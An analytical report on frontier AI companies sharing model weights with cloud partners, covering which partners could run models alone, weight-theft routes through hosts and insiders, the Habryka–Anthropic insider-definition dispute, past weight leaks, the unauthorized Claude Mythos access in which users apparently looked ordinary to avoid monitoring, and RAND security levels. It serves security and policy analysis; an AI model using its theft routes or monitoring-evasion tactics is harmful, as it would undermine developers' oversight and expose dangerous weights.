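# Sharing frontier AI weights and know-how with large partners: effects on theft, coordination and the number of actors able to deploy

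## What partners receive from frontier developers, and which could run the models alone

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They currently include the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most developers, the companies that train these models, depend on larger partners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google and sell their models through those companies' cloud services. OpenAI also licenses its technology to Microsoft. Copies of some frontier models are therefore stored in the data centres of companies that did not develop them.

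People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether sharing frontier weights and know-how with large partners makes one more likely. Extra copies give thieves more targets, and extra companies with a working model could release it carelessly. But a second company with inside knowledge of a model might check the developer's claims about it, or keep a service going if the developer fails. These effects depend on what the partner receives. A partner might only forward its customers' questions to Anthropic and bill them, or it might have Claude on its own disks and be able to run it without asking Anthropic.

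### Weights, training, inference and know-how

A language model is a mathematical procedure with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer has it predict each next word fragment in enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later training rewards useful answers and finished tasks. Training takes a great many specialised chips and months of work, and it produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive.

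Inference is the running of a finished model. Software loads the weights onto chips, converts the user's question into numbers, and computes the answer one fragment at a time, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning, which falls between training and inference, is a short extra round of training on an existing model. It can teach the model specialized work or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

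Anthropic's accounts for its stock-market listing give a rough idea of what it costs to run models and to develop them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which about $2.4 billion went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. The second figure includes some inference, because Anthropic uses Claude internally. But the $2.4 billion supported a business with $16.3 billion of revenue in those six months, so an organisation that wanted to run a few copies for its own purposes would need to spend only a small fraction of that amount.

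Know-how is what a developer has learned about making and running models but has not published, including which data to use, which training recipes failed, and how to keep a training run on many thousands of chips from collapsing. It also includes the code that implements this knowledge. Weights and know-how can be transferred separately. A partner that receives only the weights can run this year's model but has little idea how to build next year's. Know-how alone doesn't give a partner a model to run today, but with enough chips and time the partner could train a comparable one.

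### What it takes to run a model alone

A partner can deploy a model alone if it could keep the model running without the developer's help. One test is whether the model would still be answering questions a week after the developer suddenly withdrew its engineers, passwords and updates.

To run a model alone, a partner needs the weights and inference software. The software is not trivial to write, because a frontier model is too big for one chip and the software has to spread the arithmetic over many chips and keep them all busy. It also depends on the make of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware, so someone has already adapted Claude to each cloud company's hardware. That doesn't show whether the cloud company holds the adapted version.

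Large partners are strongest in chips and staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion on computing with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The developer rents computing from these partners. A company that operates data centres on this scale also employs people who can keep a large model running, though perhaps clumsily at first.

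The last requirement, practical control, is the hardest for outsiders to judge. A partner has it if it can start, stop and copy the model without a key or an approval that only the developer can give. A partner that owns the building can pull a drive out of a rack, but if the weights on it are encrypted, they are useless without the key. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips work on them, so the machine's operator cannot easily read them. An operator who cannot read the weights might still be able to launch another copy of the model, depending on who controls the system that releases the keys.

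A partner's legal right to run a model is separate from its ability to do so. A host may be able to run a model that it has no right to use, in which case only the contract and the courts prevent it from doing so. A start-up might hold a generous licence but own no chips. When a licence expires, the partner still has the files unless someone deletes them.

A partner's ability to run a model alone also applies only to the version it has at the time. Amazon began selling OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June 2026 and had made its successor, GPT-5.6, generally available by July 9 (Amazon, 2026). A partner cut off in June would still have had a working model, but it would soon have been out of date.

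### Forms of sharing, from least to most

**Resale of access.** Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A company can sell access without having the weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two ways to buy Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models. Under the one labelled "hosted on Anthropic", the model stays on infrastructure that Anthropic runs. A pure reseller learns something about prices and customers, which Anthropic warned investors about. But it fails the test's first requirement, because it has nothing to run if the developer cuts the connection.

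One way to buy Claude on Microsoft's Foundry, "hosted on Azure", puts the model in Microsoft's data centres while Anthropic operates the inference. Microsoft has the chips, which it describes as Nvidia Blackwell Ultra systems, surely has capable staff, and holds the weights on its premises in some form. It lacks practical control of them, and perhaps the software to run them. How secure Anthropic's control is depends on the encryption and the keys, and Anthropic gave no detail about either in its announcement. The arrangement can be much the same when a developer rents ordinary cloud machines. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) mentions a deal from the previous summer under which OpenAI would run its services on Google's cloud. Extra hosts affect the risk of theft even when they could not run the model themselves.

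**Copies that the partner runs.** Amazon runs copies of other companies' models on Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation page, Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates a "Model Deployment Account" for each supplier in each region where Bedrock is available. The supplier delivers its model, and Amazon makes a full copy of the supplier's inference and training software inside the account. After that, the supplier has no access to the account. Amazon presents this as a privacy feature because it prevents suppliers from seeing customers' questions. As for whether Amazon could run the models alone, it has the models, the software, the chips, the staff and, apparently, control.

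**A licence to modify and build on the model** adds the right, and usually the tools, to fine-tune the model, shrink it or build new products from it. A partner with such a licence could run the model alone if it really holds the files. It can also change the model's behaviour, including its safeguards, which a partner that only operates the model may not be set up to do. Such changes take far less computing than training a model from scratch.

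Reading a developer's confidential research methods can later help a partner train its own models, but it does not help the partner run the developer's current model. How much of the developer's skill a partner can gain this way is a question about how know-how spreads.

**Licensing the models and hiring the team.** In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his AI start-up, Inflection, and paid for a licence to Inflection's models. A buyer in such a deal gets the weights, the legal right to use them, and the people who know why the models were trained the way they were. If the buyer already owns chips, it can run the model alone almost at once and has a fair chance of training the next one.

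The order is approximate. Research access ranks above a licence to modify because it extends further into the future, but a partner could have research access without that licence and be unable to run the models at all.

### The current deals

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the most extensive, and the companies have published more of its terms than is usual. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the October 2025 version, which divided Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property almost along the line between weights and know-how. Rights to models and products ran through 2032. Rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, ended in 2030, or earlier if a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches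 people across most kinds of work.

The text then lists what does not count as research: model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and anything to do with data centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The key sentence is hard to parse in Microsoft's version, which lacks a comma after "Beyond that", but reasonably clear in OpenAI's version of the same terms, which includes it. Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research do count as research, so a model that OpenAI withholds from the public may come under the shorter-lived right.

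The October terms give Microsoft the legal rights it needs to run OpenAI's models alone, including rights to the weights and to the code that runs and tunes them. These rights don't prove that Microsoft has the files, but it owns the data centres and, as Foley notes, has built OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Azure OpenAI. It could very likely keep those models running. The terms also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

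When OpenAI later announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the October terms still applied, but they amended those terms on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical summaries titled *The next phase of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but the licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. The loss of exclusivity removes an obstacle to other companies receiving a similar licence, without reducing what Microsoft can run.

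The word "research" does not appear in the April summary, so it is unclear whether the licence still treats research separately from everything else. If the amendment left unmentioned terms unchanged, Microsoft can still see OpenAI's methods until 2030. If the April list describes the whole licence, the licence now covers only models and products. "Models and products" was the October label for the longer-lasting half of the licence, so its reuse suggests that the distinction survives, but it does not show what happened to the research half.

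Without the contract itself, it is unknown whether the AGI clause could still end Microsoft's research rights. Foley concludes that the clause has gone, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that the amendment removes it entirely. If so, one of the two events that would have ended those rights no longer exists. But the only relevant wording in the published summary is that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which is weak evidence for a claim about research rights. The answer might affect Microsoft's ability to train a rival model, but it doesn't affect the test for running a model alone.

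OpenAI's models reached Amazon in a limited preview one day after the amendment (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents come to AWS*), and general sale followed within weeks. Amazon says the GPT-5.6 models run on Bedrock's own inference engine, which suggests that Amazon supplies the software as well as the chips. Amazon also advertises "zero operator access at the chip", which seems to mean that its own staff cannot look into the chip while a model is running. Neither this claim nor the general rule about Deployment Accounts establishes whether Amazon could start further copies without OpenAI's agreement. The rule names no supplier, and OpenAI may have negotiated something stricter with Amazon. Amazon could probably run these models alone, but this is less certain than in Microsoft's case.

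Claude is the most instructive example because three clouds offer the same model on different terms. In April 2026 Sondre (2026), a customer writing on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, complained that Claude on Foundry still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while on Amazon's and Google's clouds it ran on the provider's own. He quoted Anthropic's documentation, which promises only for those two clouds that no conversation data goes to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the difference in guarantees remained. Anthropic therefore seems to play no part when a customer uses Claude through Amazon or Google. For Amazon, this fits the description of the Deployment Accounts and makes it likely that Amazon could run Claude alone. The inference is weaker for Google. The model runs on Google's machines and Google plainly has the skill, but the promise about customers' data does not establish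 who holds the keys to the weights.

On Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Anthropic operates the inference even though Claude can now run on Azure hardware. At first it offered only two models there, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and directed customers who wanted others to its own servers. Limiting the selection gave Anthropic a modest form of control, because a host cannot run models it has not received.

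Anthropic attached 33 exhibits when it filed for its listing on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews them. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a lease for chips, with large parts blacked out under a rule that lets companies omit private or confidential terms that are not material. Rijo's list includes no contract for hosting or reselling Claude, so outsiders still cannot tell which partners could run Claude on their own.

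Apple's use of Gemini is the hardest to classify. In a January 2026 joint statement (Google, 2026), the two companies announced that Apple would base the next generation of its own models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Apple's AI features would still run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling requests too heavy for a phone. AppleInsider reads this as Gemini technology operating under Apple's rules, so Apple probably holds and controls the weights of the resulting models. These could be fine-tuned versions of Gemini or smaller models that Apple trained on Gemini's outputs (a technique called distillation). Any model that fits on a phone is well short of the frontier. CMOtech pointed out that the companies disclosed neither the commercial arrangements nor the governance.

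In the table below, "yes" means a company has published the fact, "likely" means it follows fairly naturally from what companies have published, and "unknown" means it does not.

| Partner and model | Weights on the partner's machines | Inference software | Chips and staff | Practical control | Legal permission | Could run it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models | Likely; licensed | Likely; licensed | Yes | Likely | Models and products through 2032, non-exclusive; research methods unknown since April 2026 | Very likely |
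| Amazon, OpenAI's models | Likely | Yes, Amazon's own engine | Yes | Unknown | To sell access; other terms unknown | Likely |
| Amazon, Claude | Likely | Likely | Yes | Likely | To sell access; other terms unknown | Likely |
| Google, Claude | Likely | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | To sell access; other terms unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Claude | Likely, for some models | Unknown | Yes | No; Anthropic operates the inference | To sell access; other terms unknown | Probably not |
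| Apple, models based on Gemini | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | To build on Gemini; terms unknown | Likely, but perhaps not a frontier model |

### Two counts

People who argue over how many organisations should have frontier AI often conflate two numbers. The first is the number that can train a frontier model. Among the companies in these deals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly can. Microsoft is a possible fourth. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that the company was building its own models, but benchmarks are needed to establish whether they are at the frontier. Apple came close to admitting that it can't train one when it concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. Outside these deals, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies may also qualify, depending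 on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as frontier.

The second number is how many organisations can run a frontier model alone. It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, because including them would bring the number into the thousands. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all run their own models. Microsoft is very likely a fourth and Amazon probably a fifth, while Apple is a doubtful sixth. Sharing has therefore added about two organisations to this number. Hosting a model or having a copy of its weights does not by itself add any to the first number.

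The total number of organisations able to run a frontier model doesn't show how many could run a particular one, which matters for theft and for any agreement to hold a model back. Google doesn't raise the total by hosting Claude, because it already runs Gemini. But if Google can run Claude without Anthropic's help, then three organisations probably can: Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

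## How extra copies and hosts widen the ways weights can be stolen

A thief can steal Claude's weights from a company that hosts the model, even if that company could not run it without Anthropic's help. The thief needs only one readable copy and can run it on rented chips anywhere. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the running cost then at less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. After a theft the developer cannot recall the copy, see what people ask it, or stop them from training away its refusals.

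RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine classes. Four classes cover ordinary hacking: exploiting faulty software, stealing passwords, defeating the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers. The other four cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the use of people whom an attacker bribes, threatens or plants. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, mostly against targets unrelated to AI.

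### What a partner adds

The theft surface is all the people, machines, sites and procedures through which someone could take the weights. A partner adds servers, administrators with passwords, and technicians who can open server cabinets. It also has its own suppliers, and a thief can start with one of them. In one of RAND's examples, attackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor to access tens of millions of records at the US government's personnel office. In another, attackers got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors, and then reached 366 companies through Okta.

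The most important thing a host adds is a second group of managers. A developer guards against its own dishonest employees by requiring a second person's approval, logging access and supervising visits, but these measures work only as long as the managers in charge want them to. A host's managers can waive the host's controls, and the developer has no authority over them. RAND describes two ways an organisation itself can give others access to the weights. An outsider, such as an investor, may gain leverage over the organisation and push for a collaboration that includes legitimate access, or its executives may knowingly grant access, often in secret. RAND was referring to the developer's executives, but a host's executives have similar power over any weights in their buildings. Amazon and Google also finance Anthropic, and Google competes with it, so they may have ordinary business reasons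 to want more access than hosting requires.

Each host's management also answers to its own government. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal weights secretly, but it warned that companies will find protecting weights significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

RAND's specialists largely agreed about attacks on software and passwords, but their opinions varied widely on attacks through physical entry, suppliers and human agents. A new partner increases the opportunities for these three kinds of attack most, so any precise figure for the added risk is a guess.

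### Copies, sites and organisations

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and treats this as a precondition for many other protections. A partnership may go against that advice, depending on what one counts.

If a cloud company serves a model from 1,000 sets of chips in one hall and then adds 100 more, the new copies add very little risk. They are behind the same doors and under the same administrators, so someone who could reach one of them could probably have reached one of the old ones. A stray copy is much more dangerous, because the security team may not know it exists. RAND lists stealing less secure copies as a separate method of theft. One of its examples is a stolen laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had kept records on 17.5 million people.

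A second site has its own guards, technicians and local suppliers, and perhaps a different government. RAND reports that on the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country. The number and location of sites matter a great deal for that kind of danger, but much less if a hacker has got into the software that manages all of a company's data centres. Amazon's Deployment Accounts are separate for each region, so selling a model in more regions probably means more sites.

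Each new organisation adds its own company-wide weaknesses, any of which may expose all its sites at once. Microsoft, one of the largest partners, has had failures on this scale. RAND reports that attackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key used it to enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equivalent in size to dozens of models at a terabyte each. RAND doesn't mention model weights in either case, but a host could lose weights through the same kinds of mistake.

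The number of organisations hosting a model and the number of sites holding its weights need not rise together. When Anthropic put two Claude models in Microsoft's data centres, it added an organisation and perhaps only a few sites, whereas another Amazon region would add a site but no organisation. The move to Microsoft probably added more ways to steal the weights than another Amazon region would, because it brought in administrators and executives who previously had no control over Claude.

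A developer that rents its computing relies on at least one other company to host its weights, even if it refuses to sell through partners. If Anthropic sold Claude only on its own website, another company's staff would still look after many of the machines. In practice, such a developer chooses between one outside host and several.

RAND also advises developers to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. In one of the sharper disagreements among its specialists, some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's partial answer is to let people work with the weights only through a restricted software interface that makes copying difficult. A host could do the same, since its staff can keep a model running without opening the weights file.

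Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published after RAND's report, describes how the company applies such advice. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

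Partners must have equivalent controls, including access logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. Anthropic's list for partners does not mention limits on outgoing data, though it may not be complete. Where the host owns the network, Anthropic would probably have to rely on the host to enforce such limits. Anthropic says it expects attacks on cloud companies, but does not mention attacks by them.

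### The dispute over Claude's hosts

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote about theft by the cloud companies themselves in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on safeguards for more capable models. Habryka argued that weights are at most as secure as the company that provides the computing.

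Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against theft of its more capable models' weights by most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions of their clouds, and Habryka inferred that the weights were in many of their ordinary data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the team carrying it out would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights. He thought Anthropic would struggle to notice, because the cloud company also controls the cameras and access records. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make such theft harder, but according to Habryka most of the measures in it were not yet standard practice in data centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own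 policy, though he did not think the choice especially reckless.

His inference about Microsoft was probably wrong when he made it. He assumed from the announcement of Claude on Foundry that the weights had gone to Microsoft's data centres, and in a postscript he guessed, without much confidence, that Microsoft's weaker security had exposed Claude to a broader set of attackers. But Claude on Foundry apparently still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure five months later. The inference is sounder for Amazon and Google, and now also applies to the models that Microsoft hosts on Azure.

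Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that hosts could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy change had addressed this. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said more directly that such theft was outside the policy's scope.

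The first answer sounds like a claim that Claude is safe from its hosts, but the later ones imply that Anthropic never promised this. All of these answers can be true, because Anthropic can apply all of ASL-3 at Amazon and still not cover an attack that ASL-3 leaves out.

#### Who counts as an insider

Whether ASL-3 leaves this attack out depends on how the policy defines "insider". In a footnote, Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, before May 14, 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

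Karnofsky thought that "insider" could naturally include a host's staff, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

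Karnofsky was counting people with authorised access to the weights, whereas Anthropic's footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights, which in a data centre could include far more people. Karnofsky said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way. His definition makes more sense as a security rule, but it undermines his defence. Under it, an executive who can walk up to a server but has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider. As Habryka pointed out, Anthropic's promise about corporate espionage would then apply to that executive.

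Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and an Amazon executive is not an internal employee of Anthropic. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

Anthropic also exempted about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can develop novel attacks. Habryka dismissed this exemption too quickly. He argued that a host would not need a novel attack to take weights from its own machines, and that a list long enough to include Amazon and Google would run well past ten. But Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, whether or not a particular theft requires them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft seem natural candidates for a list of the ten most capable. Anthropic exempted such groups on the grounds that the model would not meaningfully increase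 their ability to do harm. That is plausible for Google, which has its own frontier model.

#### Would a host try it?

Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. His implied chance of a successful theft is lower, since an attempt could fail. He did not explain how he reached either number. His year ends in November 2026, but a lack of reported attempts by then would be only weak evidence against him, because a successful theft might never become public.

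In the discussion beneath Clinton's reply, Habryka copied an exchange with Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who found the idea absurd. Hodak first objected that Microsoft had far more to lose than to gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best frontier model, that stealing Claude's weights made this 10% more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10%. On those assumptions the theft is worth about 3% of the company's value, so even with a 10% chance of getting caught, it pays unless discovery would cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value.

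Hodak replied that executives do not make such calculations about felonies that could send them to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what Habryka thought was a smaller gain. The comparison shows that a large company can commit a serious fraud, but a cloud company that stole from a customer would frighten all its other customers and put Anthropic's very large computing contracts at risk. Hodak's argument is stronger for now, though it would weaken if a host came to think that its survival depended on catching up with a rival.

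The risk of catastrophe also depends on what the thief would do with the weights. A cloud company that secretly took Claude's weights would probably study them, use them to improve its own models, and have strong reasons to keep them from anyone else. Karnofsky said that at the current level of capability he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and that theft by a host did not noticeably increase that danger, though it could with more capable models. This seems right. An outside attacker who gets in through a host is a greater worry than the host itself, because the weights could then go to anyone and the attack would not need an executive's approval.

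One commenter on Habryka's post argued that poor security might help, because a developer might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a training run if rivals could steal the result, and outsiders could use stolen weights to check whether a secret model was dangerous. The commenter admitted that relying on theft would be a terrible way to audit anyone. It would work only if the thieves were careful, and there is no reason to expect that.

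#### The 2026 policy

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also set itself public security goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One goal is to keep central records of its important development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders.

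Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is to explain how its models' abilities, the threats and its safeguards relate, and to address the gaps between its current security and the security it recommends for the industry. The public versions omit some material, partly for public safety and to protect intellectual property. In some cases outside experts must review a report with few or no omissions, although Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews.

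Three smaller revisions followed by the end of May. Neither the February announcement nor Anthropic's notes on those revisions define an insider or mention theft by a host's executives. A Risk Report would be the natural place to clarify both points. An outside reviewer who saw the passages about cloud partners could also check Clinton's assurance without making the details public. Habryka's charge of a broken promise concerned a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, but its hosts have physical access to the machines under any policy.

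### Leaks by people who had permission

The best-known leaks of model weights began with people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and by early March someone had put the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

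Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given complete files to outsiders, so one person could leak them. This supports RAND's advice to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. The leaks are much weaker evidence about Amazon or Google, which have little reason to let an employee take a copy home and would lose far more from a leak than an academic laboratory or a small customer would. They would be more relevant to a partner that gives the files to its own customers to run on their own premises.

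RAND's short list of known leaks includes none from a large cloud company. This is mildly reassuring, but the list dates from 2024 and covers only leaks that became public. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Such intruders usually go undetected for years.

#### Access to Claude Mythos

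In the 2026 case of Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, outsiders seem to have used the model without taking its weights. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected companies because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that a group interested in unreleased models had been using it regularly. The group combined information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment start-up, with the knowledge of a person who had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of another company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment.

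The Tom's Hardware article *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. Both accounts rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they do not confirm each other. Neither mentions stolen weights.

People who have access to a model but not its weights must send their requests to a copy on someone else's servers, so the developer can monitor what they ask, block some of it, and cut them off. The developer can do none of this once they have the weights. Temporary access to a model like Mythos could still lead to serious harm, because a determined group might find and exploit many software flaws before anyone stopped it. The group that gained access to Mythos reportedly asked only for harmless things such as simple websites, which Tom's Hardware describes as a way to avoid Anthropic's attention. If so, monitoring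 was of limited use against people who took care to look ordinary.

The vendor was a contractor, not one of the cloud companies that host Claude, so the episode provides little evidence about security at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But the group got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, helped by information that a different company had lost, so adding a partner can make theft from the others easier even if that partner never holds the weights.

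## When a partner's security lowers the risk of theft

A partner may guard weights better than the company that trained them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centres, design some of their own chips, and have spent years protecting other organisations' secrets. They can spread the cost of security over many customers, whereas a young developer must build its defences while its staff and computing capacity grow very fast.

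RAND supports this argument for companies with weak security. It counts a cloud provider's data centre among the most basic protections, and warns that a company at that stage is more likely to create new flaws by writing its own security software than to fix known ones. A developer can copy some of a large company's practices. According to Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, major technology companies already widely required a colleague's approval for access to critical systems, and small AI companies could do the same. A large company's staffing is harder to match. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work on its security reforms at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months.

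But a large company also has more employees, more old software and more attackers than a start-up, so its copy of the weights isn't necessarily safer.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale makes it easier to compare companies' security. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop, and RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks are needed to stop them.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of measures |
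|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-step login; a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people; software interfaces that make copying difficult |
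| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; eight independent layers |

RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

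If a developer at SL4 gives its weights to a partner at SL3, the weights are in effect protected only at SL3, because a thief can go after the least protected copy.

Companies do not publish their security levels. The most informed public estimate comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on security (Thiergart, 2025). She judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2. Her estimate is a personal one, based on dealing with the companies, and is now well over a year old. If it was about right, an ordinary state operation could probably have stolen the weights from most developers, and a partner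 at SL3 would have been at least as safe a place to keep them.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

The task force has since published preliminary requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It also assumes that the developer is close to automating its own AI research, and that its models would be worth more for that work than for sale to customers.

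In their design, all work on the protected models happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which run only approved and signed code. Each enclave must fit in one building. A physical limit on outgoing data makes sending a set of weights out of the enclave very slow, even if every other defence fails. Large transfers must be made on encrypted drives, which may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

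A partner could help a developer build such a place. Shielded rooms and specialised hardware take years to prepare, and large cloud companies already plan buildings and order chips that far ahead. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Selling the model through a partner is much harder to reconcile with the draft. A model on a network without outside connections cannot serve customers, and Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for development, training and internal use. RAND made an exception to full isolation for models offered to the public, but said that protecting those models at SL5 needed further research. For now, a developer that wants SL5 for a model would probably have to keep it off services such as Amazon's Bedrock.

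The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help. A cloud company would face that problem too. Its security team may be bigger than an AI developer's, but the company doesn't have an intelligence agency's power to investigate its employees.

### Microsoft's record

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of a security failure at one of the largest partners. The board, made up of US officials and private experts, investigated the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key, apparently the same theft that RAND cites.

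In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that prove a user has logged in, so they could issue passes to themselves. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It had also intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the hackers open business and government accounts too.

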